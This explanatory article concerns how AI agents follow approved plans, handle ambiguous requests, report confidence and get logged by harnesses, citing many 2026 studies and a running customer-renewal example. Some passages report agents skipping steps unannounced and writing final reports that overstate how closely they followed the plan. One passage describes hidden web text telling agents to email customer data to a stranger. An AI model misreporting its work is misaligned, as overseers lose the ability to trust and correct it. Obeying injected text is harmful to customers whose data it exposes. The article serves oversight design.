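The headline gains are from 48 to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Merely including a plan in the prompt raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld by four percentage points compared with no plan, and on SWE-bench Verified the model did slightly better without one.

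The 92% comes from the method with several attempts, usually three or four, and the extra attempts explain some of it. To measure how much, Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge choose among the attempts. It reached 52.6%. Counting every task with at least one successful attempt as solved raised the figure only to 60.0%, so extra attempts don't explain most of the gain. The method also requires an environment that can be reset between attempts, so the renewal agent couldn't use it to send 1,150 emails.

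The fixed list comes closest to what a manager might mean by "do exactly what I approved". It brought a modest gain on ALFWorld and almost none on bug fixes, and on WebArena it scored ten points lower than leaving the plan in the prompt. The larger gains came from methods that also divided the work or tried alternatives, usually with more calls to the model. Those gains are good evidence that how software carries out a plan affects the result, but much weaker evidence that keeping steps in order helps by itself.

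The software enforced the order in which it handed out steps, but the agent could still fail to complete them. On SWE-bench Verified, under the fixed list, DeepSeek completed an average of 1.4 of its 4.8 planned steps within the action limit. It finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks but fixed 37% of the bugs.

For the renewal notices, it therefore makes sense to enforce only the limits that protect the customers. The harness could block the mail program until the manager has approved the five examples, then allow 50 messages, and release the others only after the check for returned mail. The agent could still choose how to search the database.

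### What a low score means

An agent that follows nine of its ten steps and skips one that turned out to be unnecessary fails the order check, just like an agent that ignored its plan, so the percentages understate how closely agents follow their plans. People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two human judges independently reviewed 100 ALFWorld runs for Oota and colleagues and agreed on 71 of them. Their kappa was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program agreed with each judge about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

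In one of the published runs, the agent planned to carry a pillow to the sofa and then fetch a second one. Instead, it issued the commands to take both pillows one after the other, checked what it was holding, and then delivered them one at a time. Whether it followed the plan depends on how literally the reader takes the plan.

An agent may also try to follow its plan and fail. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave GPT-5 nano, a small model, tasks on live websites, with plans based on the steps human experts considered essential. It completed every step in only 38.5% of the plans. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and when it went directly to a web address, the page didn't exist about a third of the time. A stricter instruction to follow the plan would not have fixed either problem.

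Some departures from a plan are improvements. Aghzal and colleagues let an agent revise its plan once after it had explored a website. The revised plans matched the experts' plans less closely, but the agent completed more of the steps and more of the tasks. On the harder bugs of SWE-bench Pro, the agents studied by Liu and colleagues often gave up on writing new tests and checked their patches with the project's existing tests. That lowers the compliance score, though a human programmer might well do the same.

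*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) connects agents' departures from their plans to an older argument by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman that people use plans as resources while acting, not as specifications of what they will do. The agents in the 2026 study abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps, and humans were no more likely to intervene later in those cases. This suggests that many departures are harmless, but the evidence is limited. People can only intervene over something they notice, and when agents had departed from the plan, their final reports tended to make the work sound closer to it than it was.

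Users complain when they notice agents departing from their plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which categorizes users' accounts of failed delegation, counts 763 cases (11.5%) in which an agent strayed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Only 35 cases (0.5%) concern an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. Complaints are a skewed sample, since an agent that sticks to a bad plan may look like one that had a bad plan to begin with. Still, the counts suggest that letting agents adapt whenever they see fit would not satisfy many users.

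The percentages therefore can't show how often an agent let its user down, which depends partly on whether the agent announced the change. If the renewal agent skips the trial of 50 notices and tells nobody, the manager still believes a safeguard is in place. If it proposes to skip the trial and explains why, the manager can refuse. The agent's actions may be the same in both runs, and both would fail the order check. Oota and colleagues recognise the difference in a second measure, in which another model judges how much of the plan the agent carried out. When the agent has explicitly revised its plan, the judge has to compare the agent's actions with the new version.

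### What a revision note should contain

tianpan.co's *Plan-and-Execute Is Marketing, Not Contract* (2026), a post on an engineer's blog, proposes that an agent should have to call one particular function whenever it wants to depart from its plan. The function records which step the agent intends to skip or replace, why, and what it will do instead.

This is a sensible minimum, but the person who approved the plan needs a little more. The reason should point to what the agent found, so that a reader can look it up in the trace. The note should also give any change in side effects, list what the agent has already done under the old plan, and make clear whether the change stays within the approved scope. In the renewal task, it might read:

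> 2:20 pm: I propose a change to step 3. I planned to fill in 1,150 notices, one for each contract that ends in January. The database shows that 30 customers have two such contracts, and you asked me to write to each customer once. I'd like to send each of these 30 a single notice that covers both contracts, which brings the total down to 1,120. I haven't sent anything yet. The standard notice has room for only one contract, so I need your approval for new wording, which I've attached with the customers' names.

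The smaller number of emails is within the limit the manager approved, so the agent could have made that change and reported it without asking. The new wording needs the manager's decision because the plan promised the standard notice. If the agent put both changes in one note without identifying the one that needed a decision, the manager might easily approve it without checking.

Agents probably need to notify the user only when a change to the plan affects other people, costs money, removes a check, alters the result or goes beyond the approved scope. If agents drop a quarter of their steps, reporting every change in a 40-step plan would produce about ten notes, most about things like the order in which the agent opened two files. The agent can record these other changes in a decision log like the one in OpenAI's PLANS.md. The harness should also keep every earlier version of the plan.

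Replanning can also become a problem. The site tianpan.co describes agents that respond to each failed action with a new plan that also fails, and it recommends limiting the number of revisions. A third or fourth revision of the same step is a good reason to stop and ask, even if the note for each revision looks reasonable.

The main weakness of revision notes is that the model has to write them, so a departure from the plan goes unrecorded if the model never calls the function that records it. The harness can catch some of these departures itself, for instance by refusing a change to a customer record when the plan allows only reading. It can't easily detect that the agent glanced at the returned mail instead of checking it properly. For such cases, someone has to compare the approved plan and its notes with the trace and look for steps with neither a matching action nor a note.

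## Assumptions, questions and stated uncertainty

An agent can follow every step of its plan and still get the task wrong if the plan assumes something the user never said. A task is underspecified if the request leaves open a choice that would change the result. For example, the renewal instruction leaves open how to handle the 60 customers with no end date.

### Four ways to handle a gap

The agent can ask the manager before continuing, assume an answer without saying so, or assume an answer and tell the manager. Sometimes it can also act in a way that is acceptable whichever answer is right. Here, it could prepare the 60 notices as drafts, which the manager can send or delete.

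Writing drafts lets the agent avoid both guessing and interrupting someone, but a person still has to look at the drafts before the contracts run out. Many tasks don't have this option. An agent that has to book a flight for one of two possible dates must either guess or ask.

A model can also mention a choice without making clear that it was one. To state an assumption properly, it has to say that there was an alternative. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous requests, gives an example in which the user wants a program to "organize" some items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting them, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B, a much weaker model, supplied code and described it as sorting the list by ID in ascending order. The description is accurate, but a user who wanted the newest items first might not notice the mismatch.

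### When to ask

The 2025 Model Spec told models to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants and to ask questions "as appropriate". OpenAI left open when a question is appropriate. A simple rule is to ask when

chance that the assumption is wrong × cost if it is wrong > cost of the interruption.

The idea predates today's agents. Bansal and colleagues describe research in which a system weighed its uncertainty about the user's goals against the benefits and drawbacks of each action.

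The table applies the rule to the 60 customers, with invented numbers and all costs in minutes of the manager's time.

| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the 60 out | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 5 | Proceed and record it |
| Email the 60 | 0.7 | 120 | 84 | 5 | Ask |

If the agent wrongly leaves some customers out of the emailing, the manager reads its note and tells it to send the missing notices, which takes ten minutes. If it wrongly emails them, the manager spends two hours answering confused customers.

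Asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is greater than the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. That threshold is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%, for leaving the customers out, and 5 ÷ 120, or about 4%, for emailing them. The agent should therefore ask before emailing them unless it is at least 96% sure that the manager wants those emails sent.

The ten-minute figure holds only if the manager learns of the assumption in time. Suppose the agent leaves the customers out without saying so, and the manager finds out in February, when some contracts have already lapsed. If repairing that takes 200 minutes, the expected repair time is 0.3 × 200 = 60 minutes, and the agent should have asked. Writing the assumption down lets the manager correct it early, which keeps the expected repair time low enough for the agent to proceed without asking.

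The rule counts the manager's time but not the trouble to customers who receive a wrong notice. It also tests each assumption separately. If an agent makes ten independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong, even though each might pass the test alone. It often makes sense to collect several small questions into one message so that the manager is interrupted only once. The agent still has to ask before stepping outside the agreed scope of autonomy, whatever the result of the calculation.

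### When the agent doesn't notice the gap

The rule doesn't help if the agent doesn't realise it is making an assumption. A search for January end dates omits the 60 customers with no end date, so the renewal agent may not notice that it has to choose how to treat them, and would then have no probability to estimate.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when part of a request is ambiguous or missing. It adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio, and used seven versions of each. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints (what the agent may do and which data it may open) were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. Software checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it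 respected the constraints of the complete version.

| Version of the request | Finished | Respected the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most runs with a missing goal ended without a finished result, so a user would at least have seen that something was wrong. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a constraint, and the user would have received what looked like a completed job.

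The 4.7% doesn't measure how reckless the agents were, because nobody had told them the rules and the researchers deliberately supplied tools that made the rules easy to break. It is more revealing that they seldom asked what they were allowed to do. Huang and colleagues used each agent's results on the complete version to estimate what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had received complete information. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The renewal instruction omits a constraint of this kind if some customers have asked the company not to email them.

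An unnoticed mistake can also damage later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains. A large drop is expected even if mistakes don't affect later work, since an agent with a 95% success rate would have only a 36% chance of completing 20 independent requests without a failure. Better evidence that mistakes damage later work is that requests failed about twice as often when the existing code already contained a mistake.

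The agents treated a request as done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time, so a second look by the same kind of model would have helped little. A short external message that verification had failed, followed by one repair attempt, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Many of these mistakes were probably ordinary bugs, but a wrong assumption would spread through later work in the same way.

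In the renewal example, adding the contracts that end in January to those that end at another time would expose the gap, because the total is 60 fewer than the database holds. An operator could require the agent to account for every record whenever it selects some from a larger set. This wouldn't reveal a misunderstood word or a missing permission, though.

### Experiments with agents that can ask

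Most experiments on asking use programming tasks, because software tests can show whether the agent guessed right. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, took the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and had a language model write a shorter, vaguer version of each. They compared three settings:

- Full: the agent received the original report and couldn't ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent received the vague version and couldn't ask questions.
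- Interaction: the agent received the vague version and had to question a simulated user, a second model that had the original report and knew which files needed changing.

If the original report didn't contain the answer to a question, the simulated user replied that it didn't have the information. All six models fixed significantly more bugs with questions than without, by up to 74% in relative terms. None did as well as it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

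Those agents had to ask questions, but in a second experiment, agents could decide whether to ask. Each agent received either the full or the vague report at random. One version of the prompt mentioned neutrally that the agent could ask questions, another strongly encouraged it to, and a third fell between the two. The table shows how often agents failed to ask about a vague report and how often they asked unnecessarily about a full one.

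| Model | Neutral: missed | Neutral: needless | Strong: missed | Strong: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts when strongly encouraged to ask questions. Llama began to ask about almost everything, Deepseek asked less, and Qwen never asked, although it was about as good at programming as Sonnet 4. An instruction to ask more can therefore change how many questions an agent asks without improving its judgement of when one is needed.

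The questions also differed in quality. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen did with six. The renewal agent could likewise look for a signed contract on the shared drive before asking the manager for an end date.

These are old models, and the simulated user was probably more patient than a real one. The vague reports also left out details, such as error messages, that people often include even in a poor bug report, so the gaps may have been easier to notice than those in real reports.

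Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split the work between two agents on a similar set of vague bug reports. One agent watched for missing information while the other changed the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair fixed 69.4% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. According to a blog post on the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the model fixed 54.8% when it couldn't ask and 70.4% when it had the full reports. The single agent that could ask therefore closed about 41% of that gap, and the pair closed about 94%.

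The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three each time. On the rest, it fixed 76.9% of the bugs, almost the same as the 77.6% that the model fixed on those tasks when it couldn't ask. The missing details therefore seem to have mattered little there. The single agent often asked late, presumably after it had settled on an approach. With a different model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked nearly nine questions per task on 87% of the tasks and reached the same 69.4%.

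*CONTRA* (2026) reports that both plain prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often miss necessary questions. Its own method collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, this method best balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding needless ones for all four models tested.

Commercial products have the same difficulty. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and other agents on programming tasks with missing information that only a person could supply. In the team's earlier tests, agents with all the information solved 80 to 90% of such tasks in at least one of three attempts. With some information missing and the standard settings, Codex solved 7% and Claude Code 3%. When Codex was told that it had to ask questions or it would fail the task, it solved 53%, and its average number of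 questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code reached only 15% even with careful tuning. It responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents ask good questions but don't know when to ask them. The results also show that whether an agent asks depends heavily on instructions the user may never see. An agent may ask nothing because of its settings, so the manager shouldn't take its silence as a sign that the request was clear.

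### What a confidence figure refers to

An agent that doesn't ask a question can still report how sure it is. Suppose the renewal agent writes that it is 70% confident. It might be unsure of a fact, such as whether a certain contract ends in January, or of an action's effect, such as whether the mail provider will block 1,150 messages sent at once. Or it might doubt the plan itself, because the manager may not want to write to customers who are already negotiating a new contract.

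Each doubt needs a different response. The agent can look up the contract, send a small batch to test the mail program, or ask the manager about the negotiations. The manager can't learn any of this from the 70% figure. The manager can't even tell from it whether about 30% of the notices are likely to be wrong or whether there is a 30% chance that all of them are.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates an agent's doubt about the request from its doubt about its next action. A shopping agent may have low confidence because the user asked for a shirt without giving a size, or because many products look alike. In Matsnev's method, the agent first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one reading) to 1 (critical details missing), and must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or more. It then rates its confidence in the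 next action separately. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) similarly distinguishes uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions.

Matsnev tested the method with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail. It usually recognised incomplete requests better than methods with a single confidence figure, but it was far from reliable. GPT-5.1 asked a question in about 48% of the incomplete household tasks and only about 11% of the incomplete shopping tasks. Using two figures may also make the agent slightly less successful. Average success across all the tasks was 28.6% with the simplest single-figure method and 27.0% with two figures. The difference is small and could be partly chance, but Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the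 request was complete and little on the task.

### How well stated confidence predicts success

An agent's confidence figures are well calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. For example, it should complete about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested calibration on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote its solution, a second agent built on the same model inspected the code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

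| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If estimates were always too high by the same amount, users could subtract it, but they would still need the estimates to be higher for good solutions than for bad ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

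Estimates made before the work began, using only the task description and the existing code, scored slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though the difference could be chance. For a task about a dark mode setting in a web browser, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it lacked the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed solutions that received an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%.

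Results are better for research tasks, but only at the last step. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the last step but no higher than 0.60 halfway through. The agents often switched to a different line of search, so their early confidence was about an approach they later dropped. On one set of questions, 87% of the runs included at least one such switch.

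The final figure was probably more useful here than in programming because a searcher can check an answer against every clue in the question, whereas a programmer can't see the hidden tests. Li and colleagues recommend using the figure to decide whether to start again. That works for a search, which changes nothing, but the renewal agent has already sent the emails by its last step.

Newer models still overestimate themselves. In the test reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100%. On the simpler version, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% were right. These confidence ratings don't help a reader find the 21 wrong answers. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had the Ultra version of the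 same model choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and settled 10.3%. Because the model picked the problems, the set probably contains many whose difficulty it had underestimated, so the gap may be smaller on tasks that people choose.

Not all models are overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often than it predicted, and two models gave better estimates than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. However, answering a quiz question is a much shorter task than the work agents do, and the model can see all the options.

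These errors matter for the decision rule because the agent supplies the probability. If the renewal agent estimates a 2% chance that emailing the 60 customers is wrong, it calculates the expected time lost as 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 minutes and sends the emails without asking. With a true chance of 70%, the expected time lost is 84 minutes. The operator should therefore have the harness require a question before any action that is hard to undo, however confident the agent is.

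### What an assumption entry should contain

When an agent does proceed on an assumption, it should record the choice it made, the alternative, the reason, what depends on the choice and how to reverse it. For the 60 customers, the entry might read:

> **Choice:** I left out the 60 customers whose records have no end date.  
> **Alternative:** I could have sent them the renewal notice too.  
> **Reason:** You asked me to write to customers whose contract ends in January, and I can't tell whether theirs do. I looked for their signed contracts on the shared drive and found none. I can still send a notice later, but I can't take one back.  
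> **What depends on it:** The total of 1,150 notices depends on this choice. If any of these 60 contracts end in January, those customers don't yet know that they need to renew.  
> **How to reverse it:** I can send the notices once you tell me which of the 60 to include. I'd need to know before 1 January, when the first of these contracts could end. Their names are in the attached list.

The alternative shows the manager that there was a decision to make. The reason separates what the manager said from what the agent inferred and cites a search that an auditor can find in the trace. If the agent adds a confidence figure, it should say what the figure refers to, such as the chance that none of these contracts end in January.

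The line on what depends on the choice matters more in longer tasks. If the agent later uses the 1,150 customers to forecast next year's revenue, it should add the forecast to the entry, so that anyone who corrects the assumption knows to correct the forecast too. If the choice can be reversed only for a limited time, the instructions for reversing it should state the deadline.

The agent should write the entry before the first step that depends on the assumption. The harness can record the time, which shows that the agent didn't make up the reason after a complaint. As with changes to a plan, trivial choices don't need an entry. The manager would want to know that the agent used last year's price list, but not that it sent the notices in alphabetical order.

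## The log of tools used and data relied on

In its entry on the 60 customers, the renewal agent wrote that it had looked for their signed contracts on the shared drive and found none. The sales manager can't confirm this from the entry alone, because the model wrote it, but can check whether the trace, which the harness writes, contains a search of the shared drive.

### How the harness writes a trace

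Since the harness runs the model's tool calls, it is in a good position to record them. A careful harness works in this order:

1. It gives the call a number and notes the time, the tool, the inputs and the parent step, meaning the larger step the call belongs to.
2. It checks the call against the permission rules and notes which rule applied or who gave approval.
3. It runs the tool.
4. It stores the result, or the error message, with the time it arrived.

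The agent has to write the first note before the tool runs, so that if the computer crashes partway through the mailing, the trace will still show that the agent had started sending.

Suppose the company's mail program accepts a whole list of recipients in one call. The main entries for the renewal task might then look like this:

| Call | Time | Parent step | Tool and inputs | Result | Permission |
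|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 am | Write the plan | Customer database: contracts ending 1–31 January 2027 | 1,150 records | Reading is always allowed |
| 7 | 2:40 pm | Send the trial batch | Mail program: standard notice to the first 50 | 49 delivered, 1 bounced | Manager approved the examples at 2:31 pm |
| 9 | 3:15 pm | Send the rest | Mail program: standard notice to the other 1,100 | 1,089 delivered, 11 bounced | Same approval |

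Together, the two send calls returned 1,138 notices delivered and 12 bounced. Neither call counts as an error, because the mail program ran normally and returned a result. An engineer who searches the trace only for failed calls would miss the 12 bounced notices.

Traces from different products would be hard to compare if every harness used its own format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has drafted one for agents. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and usually a parent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the operations, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and lists the fields for each. The span for invoking an agent must include the operation's name and the AI service's provider. It must also include the agent's version, the conversation's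 identifier and the data source if these exist, and the type of error if the operation failed. The text of the prompt is optional, so a trace can follow the conventions without containing any of the model's input.

The conventions are still marked "Development" and change often. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in five successive releases. One renamed the field for the provider, another added conventions for MCP (a protocol that connects agents to tools), and a later one required the tool's name in the title of each tool span. An auditor comparing older and newer logs may have to translate between versions. Products have adopted the format anyway. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, Claude Code can produce data in it, including the conversation's identifier and tool names.

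The permission column is the least standard part of the table. TinyFish points out in a blog post that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what limits. That is enough for a developer tracing a fault, but an auditor can tell whether the manager approved call 9 only if the operator chose to record approvals.

### What the log can prove

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' work, sorts the links in a record by where they come from. The harness records some links as it runs, a person or another model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, for instance by citing a source. The survey considers the declared links the weakest. The renewal agent can claim a search it never made, but it can't add that search to a log it has no access to, or delete an email from that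 log.

This advantage covers only actions that pass through the harness separately. If the agent writes a small program that sends the notices and then runs it, the trace may contain only a "run program" entry and whatever the program printed. The operator would also have to record network traffic or stop such programs from sending mail. The harness also can't verify that a tool's answer is right. For example, mail programs typically count a message as delivered once the recipient's server accepts it, even if it ends up in a spam folder.

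The log also can't show whether the model understood a result. The harness put "11 bounced" into the prompt, but the model may have ignored it. The agent's later actions give some evidence, since an agent that looks up the addresses has evidently noticed the problem. But if it carries on without doing so, a reader can't tell whether it overlooked the bounces or considered them unimportant.

The influence of data is similarly hard to establish. Suppose the agent opened last year's price list before it filled in the notices, and someone later asks whether the prices came from that list. Wang and colleagues distinguish use from dependence. The model used the list if the harness gave it the list, which the harness can record. The notices depended on the list only if they would have been different without it, and testing that requires removing the list and running the step again. Each suspected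 link needs its own replay, and probably several, because a model's output can vary from run to run. The replays also need a test version of the mail program so that they don't send customers more notices.

More detailed logging therefore stops helping at some point. Wang and colleagues advise an operator who needs an auditable agent to log each step, then spend the remaining budget on replay tools and on rules for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Recording every word the model generates would provide neither. Wang and colleagues base this advice on an argument about an imaginary system and report no test of it. The argument is still sound, because a log of what happened can't show what would have happened if the agent had read something else.

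### Linking a claim to its source

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data or a claim came from and what was done to it, and it connects the events in a trace. The usual vocabulary comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. It describes entities (things, such as a file or a list), activities (events that use or produce things, such as a search) and agents. In PROV-DM, an agent is anyone or anything that bears some responsibility, so the sales manager is one too. A plan is an entity, so a record can link an activity to the version of the plan that applied at the time.

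Suppose the renewal agent reports that 1,138 customers have received the notice. The chain behind that claim would include these links:

| Link | Relation | How a reader can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The search read the customer database | Use | Harness log |
| The search produced a list of 1,150 contracts | Generation | Harness log |
| The send calls took their recipients from that list | Use | Harness log |
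| The agent acted for the sales manager | Delegation | Operator's record of permissions |
| The figure 1,138 comes from the two send results | Derivation | Adding 49 and 1,089 |
| The send results justify the claim | Support | Comparing the results with the claim |

The first five relations come from the W3C standard, which describes how things came about but doesn't compare their contents. Wang and colleagues therefore add the support relation. In this case, the agent added the figures correctly, but they count messages rather than customers. If some customers have two contracts that end in January, fewer than 1,138 customers received a notice, and the claim is false even though its origin is fully documented.

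W3C warns that when an activity uses one thing and produces another, the second doesn't necessarily derive from the first. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. Similarly, a log entry showing that the agent opened the price list doesn't prove that the prices in the notices came from it.

Citations are a familiar form of provenance, but an agent may cite a source that doesn't support its claim or leave out one that does. Both failures can occur even when the trace has no missing entries, so someone has to read the source and the claim together to find them.

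Provenance links can also be traced from a source to everything that relied on it. If the manager learns that the end dates in the database ignore extensions, they can follow the links from the database to the list, the 1,150 notices and any revenue forecast based on them. The links can also expose an attack. Someone might hide text in a web page that tells agents to email customer data to a stranger. A plain log would show that the agent read the page and later sent an email, but a log that also records where each input came from would show that the address came from the page.

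No accepted test yet measures how well a system does all this. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and catalogued 25 sets of tests, none of which covered the whole chain from evidence and tool results through the agent's memory to the final answer and the repair of mistakes. They found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some. Testing is difficult partly because there is often no single right answer. Two careful people can reasonably disagree about whether the chain should include a document that the agent read but didn't need.

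### When a choice of tool needs a reason

Most tool calls don't need a written reason. For example, it is obvious why the renewal agent looked for customers in the customer database. A written reason is useful when the agent rejected a safer or cheaper alternative, when the tool accesses private data, or when the call has lasting effects.

The harness knows which tool the agent called, but not which others it considered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* includes an optional field for the definitions of all the tools available to the agent. With that list, a reader can see that a safer tool existed and ask why the agent didn't use it. Only the model can supply the answer. For the renewal task, it might write:

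> **Tool:** Full customer export, which includes phone numbers and payment history.  
> **Alternative:** Contract search, which returns only names, addresses and end dates.  
> **Reason:** Some customers have asked us not to email them. The export shows who they are, but the contract search doesn't.  
> **Limits:** I'll read only the email preference and delete the export when I've finished.

The manager or an engineer can check this reason by seeing whether the contract search shows email preferences, without knowing anything about the model's reasoning. They couldn't check a reason such as "the export is more suitable". After reading the entry, the engineer might also add the missing field to the contract search so that later runs don't need the export.

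An expense can also justify an entry. If a commercial service charges $2 to look up a contract, the agent would spend $120 to find the 60 missing end dates, and it should note that it tried the free shared drive first.

The harness can refuse to run certain tools until the model gives a reason, though a reason given beforehand isn't necessarily what led the model to make the call. A model can nearly always produce a plausible reason, so if the operator requires one for every call, the few reasons that matter will be hard to find among hundreds of routine ones.

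### The Minimal Explanation Packet

One proposal would combine plans, tool calls and evidence in a single file, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It comes from Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Groningen. They propose that an agent system produce one packet for each decision, with six parts:

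- a short summary of the plan, including the main decision points and rejected alternatives;
- references to the evidence, with a hash of each source (a short code computed from the content, which changes if the content does);
- the tool calls, with inputs, outputs and errors;
- any safety rules the run triggered, and any differences in treatment between groups of people;
- signatures and timestamps;
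- an estimate of energy use, carbon emissions and computing steps.

A program then decides whether to release the result. It requires a signed packet whose hashes match the trace, enough agreement between the plan and the trace, and a small enough difference between groups. If any check fails, the program flags the decision, alerts a person and reverses what the agent did.

The proposal's strengths are that the same record can give a user a plain summary and an auditor the signed details, and that it has room for rejected alternatives, which ordinary logs leave out. But the published example lists only one rejected tool, a Bing search, and gives no reason for rejecting it, so a reader can't tell whether the search would have been safer or cheaper. None of the record's six parts is for assumptions, so the renewal agent's decision about the 60 customers would have no obvious place. The record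 does include an energy estimate, which seems strange for a record described as minimal.

The release checks are harder to defend. The example gives a single run its own scores for gender and age, although a difference between groups normally shows up only across many decisions. Raza and colleagues also don't say how much agreement between plan and trace is enough. Oota and colleagues found that people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, so a strict threshold would probably block sound work.

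Timing is also a problem. A system can hold back an answer to a question until the packet passes its checks. But in the renewal task, the packet is complete only after the emails have gone out, which no program can reverse. The operator would have to run the checks after the examples are approved and before the first send call.

Raza and colleagues acknowledge that they leave a deployed system, a working implementation and a user study for future work. *From Features to Actions*, another project with Vector Institute researchers, compares the packet's structure for single predictions and for agents. Nobody has shown that the packet helps a reader find a mistake, so for now it is best treated as a checklist for people who design logs.

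### Sub-agents and old results

Suppose the renewal agent divides the last 1,100 notices among four sub-agents, 275 each. Each sub-agent sends its notices and replies "finished". If the harness logs only the main agent, the trace contains four requests and four replies but none of the send calls, so it has no record of the 11 bounces.

To fix this, every entry a sub-agent produces should carry the identifier of the whole run and the number of the call that started the sub-agent. A program can then join the traces and check that each of the four requests has a sub-trace. This is fairly simple when all the agents run in one system. If a sub-agent runs on another company's service, that company has to accept the identifier, keep its own log and agree to share it, and the customer may have to negotiate these terms in the contract. Raza and colleagues would have each agent issue its own packet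 and link the packets in the same way.

Even a complete set of traces doesn't establish who was responsible for a mistake. Wang and colleagues note that a log can show that a sub-agent produced a message, but not whether the outcome would have been different without that message. Finding that out also requires a replay.

An old result can also look new in the log, because a tool may save time by returning a stored (cached) copy of an earlier answer. If the renewal agent repeats its search at 2:35 pm and receives the copy from 10:02 am, the trace will show a fresh search that returned 1,150 records, but the list will still include a customer who renewed at noon. OpenTelemetry's conventions for invoking an agent include cache fields, but these count prompt text stored by the AI provider and don't show whether a search result is old.

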